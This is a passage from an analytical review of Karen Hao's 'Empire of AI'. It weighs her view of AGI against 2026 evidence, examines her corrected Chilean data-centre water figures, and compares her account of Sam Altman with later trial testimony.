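The book's argument fits people who ask for binding public limits much less well. In 2024 several safety organisations backed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. OpenAI opposed it, Anthropic lobbied to weaken it, and the governor vetoed it. If fear of advanced AI simply served the companies, they should have welcomed a law based on it. Hao could fairly answer that the bill ignored the harms she cares about most, but it would have taken some control away from insiders.

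Whether belief in AGI serves the powerful is a separate question from whether anyone can build it. In the 1940s, the belief that an atomic bomb was possible gave a small group of officials enormous secret power, and that belief was correct. The distinction also helps Hao, because the pursuit of AGI could do harm even if AGI can't be built. The writer Cal Newport, for example, thinks superintelligence is a fairy tale but argues that chasing it does real damage, and he accuses OpenAI of negligence in its hurry to do well on a hacking test.

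### Faith or forecast

The main objection to Hao's account is that she treats AGI as a faith when it is an empirical question. The objection is serious, even though few people in the AI safety community seem to have answered the book at length. The best-known reply from an effective altruist, Andy Masley's, was about its water figures. Dessewffy, in *Too early to tell*, thinks AI's future form is far from certain, but he is a general reviewer who shares many of Hao's worries.

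Researchers can measure what machines do without a theory of intelligence, just as people measured temperature long before they knew what heat was. OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work and does not mention intelligence. Hao herself reads the definition as a plain statement that the company wants to automate jobs, and if she is right, it is not meaningless.

Her report of what doomers believe also reads more like an argument than a creed. They think the brain works by computation, so enough data and computing power will eventually reproduce what it does. Digital minds could then share what they learn perfectly, while people have to rely on talking, so the digital minds would improve much faster. They also say that no species has ever kept control of a superior one. Any of these steps may be wrong, and the last is a loose analogy. But people can argue about them with evidence,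 and the laboratories have been testing the claim about data and computing power since GPT-2.

In January 2026 Hao told The Intercept that in a 2025 survey 75 per cent of AI researchers did not think "we're on the path to AGI". She did not name the survey, but the figure closely matches one published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In that survey, 76 per cent of the 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This finding is narrower than the one she gave, because a researcher who expected AGI within ten years from some new method would be among the 76 per cent. The survey was good evidence in 2025 for her doubts about scaling, but it does little to support calling AGI a religion.

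In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. "Quantifying the mathocalypse", an analysis by djbinder on LessWrong (December 2026), counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. Its forecasters gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Hao would call most of these forecasters doomers, and they could easily be wrong. But their main evidence is an estimate, which other people can check, of how much AI already speeds up one laboratory's research.

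Given this evidence, Hao is wrong to say that belief in AGI is "purely based on belief." Nobody has shown that AGI is here, and mathematics is an unusually favourable test because a proof is either right or wrong, while most paid work is messier. The survey's respondents may even have been technically right, since the laboratories changed their training methods as well as adding scale. But expecting AGI fairly soon is now an ordinary forecast supported by a good deal of evidence.

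Hao's case for small, specialised AI systems also weakened in 2026. "GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities" (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that the company's general-purpose models could design new proteins, a task previously done by specialised systems like those Hao recommends. Specialised models still helped to supply sequences and choose candidates, so they remain useful. But giving up the large models would now mean giving up real scientific results, which makes Hao's promise of the benefits of AI "without any of the costs" harder to believe.

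Hao's claims about resource use, labour and power still hold. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not improve a data worker's wages or a town's water supply, and companies can still choose a convenient definition of AGI because there is no agreed one. Her point about power is stronger than before, because who controls these few companies matters far more if they really are close to replacing the best researchers than if they are selling a myth.

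Some insiders have begun to say similar things. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), he proposed laws that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause. Axios reported in "AI leaders beg" (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

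Hao does not seem to have responded publicly to either call. Amodei's plan fits her theory poorly, because she describes him as a founder who wants more control, and he is asking the government to take some of it. Under the plan, though, Anthropic would still build ever stronger models, a couple of months later than it otherwise would. If the companies help to pass such a law and then obey it, that will be evidence against her theory. If they praise the idea but lobby until the details are removed, as happened in California, their behavior will look very much like what she described.

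## How the book was received and how its facts have held up

*Empire of AI* came out in May 2025 and became a bestseller in the United States and abroad. Hao lists five prizes on her website, including the LA Times Book Award and the New York Public Library's award for journalism. In March 2026 the National Book Critics Circle (2026) gave her its nonfiction award. The committee's chair, Christoph Irmscher, called the book "a gripping tale in which there are no heroes, not even tragic ones".

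### Two reviews

Critics agreed more about Hao's reporting than about her argument. In *The True Threat of OpenAI*, a review for The Nation, Deck (2025) admired the history of the company and found the comparison with empire compelling, especially where Hao reports on specific people and places. But he complained that she keeps leaving that argument for episodes of "corporate intrigue" in San Francisco.

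*Book Review*, in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, made nearly the opposite complaint. It covered Hao's book alongside *The Optimist*, Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, the day before both came out. The reviewer called Hao's reporting exemplary but thought her polemics kept spoiling it, and preferred Hagey's tighter book. Even so, the reviewer found Hagey sometimes too quick to give Altman the last word, and thought Hao's book more damning.

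The reviewer also objected to Hao's dismissal of AGI and pointed out that she never considers how a machine able to do most paid work would affect the economy. She treats catastrophic risks as a distraction, "as though risks shouldn't be addressed until they're on our doorstep". She favours open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but says almost nothing about the harm people do with them.

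The reviewer also disliked Hao's use of history. Hao argues that new technologies promise progress but tend to reverse it for people without power, and she cites the cotton gin, which intensified slavery. Transformer answered that technology has raised life expectancy and living standards over time. Both claims can be true, since gains over two centuries did not help someone enslaved in 1820. The reviewer also thought that comparing AI with slavery and colonialism risked trivialising them. Hao had given a similar warning in 2022.

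### What safety-minded readers took from it

In 2020, one effective altruist advised others on the movement's forum not to trust Hao. After the book appeared, a reader who found it frightening that Altman had so much power over OpenAI used it as evidence against him on LessWrong, a forum where many people in the AI safety community write. The post, *Sam Altman's track record of manipulation*, lists quotations from the book with page numbers.

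Many of the passages describe Altman telling people what they wanted to hear. In private conversations before OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, he told the safety staff he agreed that the company should invest more in safety research, and told the product staff to keep going. In 2024 he said that Jan Leike, a departing head of safety research, was not worried about how much computing power his team received. Two days later Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

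During the November 2023 crisis, the directors accused Altman of falsely telling Sutskever that the board member Tasha McCauley wanted Helen Toner to step down. According to Hao, Altman mumbled to McCauley, "Well, I thought you could have said that."

The person who compiled the list recommended the book but called half of it a hit piece. They apologised for the irony of concentrating on Altman when one of Hao's main themes is that the industry ignores powerless people. Their post covered the other half, about empires taking resources from poor countries, in one sentence. That sentence mentioned drinking water for cooling data centres, and a commenter replied that it had put them off reading the book.

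The compiler defended Hao by quoting her claim that a data centre in Chile could use more than a thousand times as much water as a town of 88,000 people. That number is impossible, but neither the compiler nor the sceptic noticed. The sceptic conceded that this was a "fair example" and asked whether Chile could have made Google build a desalination plant.

### The water in Cerrillos

In 2019, during a long drought, Google applied to build a data centre in Cerrillos, a municipality on the edge of Santiago. Members of a local water campaign, MOSACAT, went through the 347-page filing and found that the data centre could take 169 litres of drinking water a second.

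Over a year that comes to 5,329,584,000 litres. Hao divided this by the residents' water use in 2019, which the local utility, SMAPA, had given as 5,097,946 litres in answer to a freedom of information request, and got 1,045. SMAPA's figure was actually in cubic metres, mislabelled as litres. A cubic metre is 1,000 litres, so the correct ratio is 1.045.

Andy Masley, who headed an effective altruism group in Washington, spotted the problem in November 2025. He calculated that Hao's figure left each resident with about 0.2 litres a day for drinking, cooking and washing, though the result is closer to 0.16 (Masley, 2025). He also found a municipal document showing that the whole water system used 54 million cubic metres in 2019. Cerrillos accounts for about a tenth of that, which is close to SMAPA's number if that number is in cubic metres.

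Another clue comes a few pages later in the same chapter, where Hao describes a data centre planned for Uruguay that would use two million gallons of water a day, which she equates with the needs of 55,000 people. At that rate, the water Google requested in Cerrillos would have supplied about 106,000 people, slightly more than the town's population.

Hao replied to Masley in the comments that the number had seemed strange to her too. Before publication, her Chilean collaborator had asked SMAPA whether it meant cubic metres, but SMAPA never answered. Chilean journalists and organisations who had followed the story then vouched for the number, so she used it. She took some care, but the mistake is harder to excuse because she had already guessed the right unit. Dividing the number by the population would have settled the matter without SMAPA. Her four fact-checkers also missed the mistake,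 as apparently did everyone who read the book in its first six months.

In her first reply, Hao promised only that her collaborator would ask SMAPA again, in person if necessary, and did not admit an error. One commenter, who had wanted the book for its account of Altman's firing, now refused to buy it on principle. Another thought Hao had behaved well by explaining where the number came from and agreeing to investigate.

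On 17 December Hao (2025) published a correction with her calculations, thanked Masley and took "full responsibility" for not checking whether the number made sense. She now writes that the data centre could use more water in a year than the population of Cerrillos. The next day Masley added a note to his post commending her.

### How much the data centre would really have used

Masley also objected that the 169 litres a second was the most that Google could draw. He argued that companies ask for enough water to cope with full servers on the hottest days and normally use far less. At its data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, Google had permission for about the same amount and used about a fifth of it. Hao rejected the objection.

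From this he estimated that the Cerrillos data centre would use about a million gallons a day. He converted that to 1.77 billion litres a year, but the correct figure is about 1.38 billion. His error overstated the data centre's water use, so the correction slightly helps his case.

| Assumption | Litres a year | Compared with Cerrillos residents' use | Compared with the whole water system |
|---|---|---|---|
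| The permitted maximum, all year | 5.33 billion | 105% | 9.8% |
| Masley's million gallons a day | 1.38 billion | 27% | 2.6% |
| The amount Google used in The Dalles | 1.04 billion | 20% | 1.9% |

Masley says Hao was wrong by a factor of 4,500. His figure combines a plain unit error, by a factor of 1,000, with his own estimate of likely use, which is based on one site in Oregon.

Hao said she kept the maximum because researchers have not agreed on how much to discount such figures, so any discount would be a guess, and because companies can ask for more water later. In Aragon, Spain, Amazon asked to use 48% more water at three existing data centres, citing climate change.

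Her wording, that the data centre "could use" this much, is defensible, but it would be clearer if she added that the figure was a ceiling. Masley's approach is more realistic for a yearly total because no one expects a data centre to run at its limit all year. The maximum matters more on a hot day in a drought, when the servers need the most cooling and the town has little water to spare.

### Water taken and water used up

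Hao's other correction concerned AI's global water use. She had written that demand for AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027, citing researchers at the University of California, Riverside. The researchers had projected that AI would withdraw that much, or 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres. Withdrawal includes all water taken from a source, even if most of it is returned, while consumption includes only water that is used up, usually by evaporation. In the next sentence of their paper, the researchers put consumption at 0.38 to 0.60 billion cubic metres, about a tenth as much.

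The difference is so large because the researchers included water used by the power stations that supply the data centres. Many power stations take in huge amounts of water for cooling and return nearly all of it. Hao had also introduced the figure with a remark about "potable—yes, potable—water", but Masley estimated that only about 3% of the total would be drinking water. Jonathan Koomey, who has studied AI's water use, told WIRED that he increasingly thinks water used by power stations should not count towards a data centre's total, since people seldom count it for other industries.

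Hao's new text refers to AI's "use" of this much "predominantly fresh" water and correctly compares it with the amount Britain withdraws. But many readers will still take "use" to mean "use up", and she does not give the consumption figure that would correct that impression.

Masley had other complaints about the chapter that led to no corrections. Hao describes Arizona's water crisis without saying how much water the state's data centres use. He found an estimate that data centres in Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, would use 905 million gallons in 2025, about 0.12% of the county's total water use, while golf courses there use 29 billion. Hao should have supplied this context.

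Masley's response to Hao's Iowa example is less fair. Hao reported that Microsoft's data centres used 11.5 million gallons of water in one month, 6% of the local district's water, while OpenAI was training GPT-4 there. Masley answered that about 70 acres of corn use as much. But most Iowa corn relies on rain and does not compete with households for the district's supply.

### What remains of the chapter

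Hao tells the story of Cerrillos after a history of colonial torture and plunder, and presents the data centre as a continuation of that history. Google asked a dry municipality for about as much water as its residents use, and would probably have taken about a quarter of that. This is a big request from an industrial customer, and a government could reasonably refuse it or accept it in return for taxes and investment. The colonial comparison would have been easy to believe if Google had really asked for a thousand times the town's water. With the actual figure, it depends on whether local people had a real say.

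The smaller number is also worrying, for a reason that did not apply to the larger one. One commenter on Masley's post pointed out that a source able to supply a thousand times the town's needs would hardly run short because of the town. A data centre that used about as much as the residents could compete with them for water. Molly Taft wrote in WIRED that a request for more than all the water a city's residents consume is "still nothing to sneeze at". Fengqi You, an engineer at Cornell University, told her that data centres' water use was not a national crisis in the United States but would be a big problem in places already short of water.

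Google never built the data centre in Cerrillos, although Masley wrote that it was "actually using" about 0.22 times as much water as the city. After residents objected, a court ordered the company to reconsider the effects of climate change on the local aquifer, and Google halted the project. The outcome does not fit well with the book's comparison of AI companies to empires, because one of the world's richest companies gave way to residents and a court. But it supports Hao's view that local resistance can work.

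Her evidence about secrecy does not depend on the sums. In Uruguay, the environment ministry refused to tell the researcher Daniel Pena how much water Google wanted, calling the number proprietary, and he had to sue to get it. WIRED describes a similar fight in Oregon, where a city spent months in court trying to stop a newspaper from learning how much water a Google data centre used.

The mistake gives readers reason to check Hao's other environmental figures, because it favoured her argument and she printed it despite her own doubts. Her reporting on the Kenyan workers and on OpenAI's leadership rests on different evidence, much of which others have since had a chance to test.

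### Altman under oath

On 6 April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Altman in The New Yorker. They had obtained memos that Sutskever compiled for the board in 2023 and, as Tech Brew reported, more than 200 pages of notes that Dario Amodei took while at OpenAI. No single document was conclusive, but Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description of the contents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

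Farrow and Marantz also had access to Altman, which Hao lacked. He spoke to them more than a dozen times. He said he did not remember several of the incidents, and he attributed the criticism partly to having avoided conflict too much, especially early in his career. Their portrait of him includes his answers but still closely resembles hers.

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman went to trial in Oakland, California, later that month. Musk argued that OpenAI had improperly abandoned its charitable purpose to become a profit-making company. His lawyers had an interest in making Altman look dishonest, but they called witnesses who had no stake in Musk's success, including several of the main figures in Hao's account of the firing.

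Mira Murati's testimony matched the book most closely. Hao had written that Altman told Murati in 2023 that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, to skip the company's safety board. When Murati asked Jason Kwon, who oversaw the lawyers, he had no idea where Altman had got that impression. Murati described this under oath and said Altman's statement was false (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* also identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo. Murati complained too of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*). Hao had described the same habit in her account of DALL-E 2.

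Toner testified that the board had no single reason for firing Altman and described a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight, CBS News reported. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Microsoft's early release of GPT-4 in India, one of the warning signs for the directors, also came up at the trial. Hao writes that a director learned of the release from an employee.

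Altman denied the charge. In ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, he speaks of "misunderstandings" and says, "I was not trying to deceive the board." Musk's lawyer named Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had testified that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them. The Mendocino Voice reported that Altman replied that he was not aware of their testimony but did not agree with it.

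The court never decided who was right or whether Altman had been dishonest. On 18 May, the jury took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jury was only advisory, but the judge agreed and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026).

The testimony still strongly supports Hao's reporting, because witnesses who could be prosecuted for lying repeated in public what she had published a year earlier. But it is only partly independent confirmation, since Hao, Hagey, The New Yorker and the court all relied on many of the same people. It shows that she reported their complaints accurately and that they stood by them. Proving that Altman meant to deceive them is harder, but many colleagues separately concluded that he did, which makes a series of innocent misunderstandings unlikely. Apart from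 his own denials, nothing reported from the trial seems to contradict her account of the firing.

### Hao in 2026

Hao maintained her larger argument after the corrections. In her August 2026 interview with The Caravan, she still rejected the idea that the industry's present course was inevitable.

China Youth Daily, the newspaper of China's Communist Youth League, reported in 2026 that Hao had once taken the goal of human-level AI at face value and now found it absurd. The paper publishes in Chinese, so "absurd" may be stronger or weaker than the word she used. But her view did change, since in 2020 she had reported the goal as a disputed bet.
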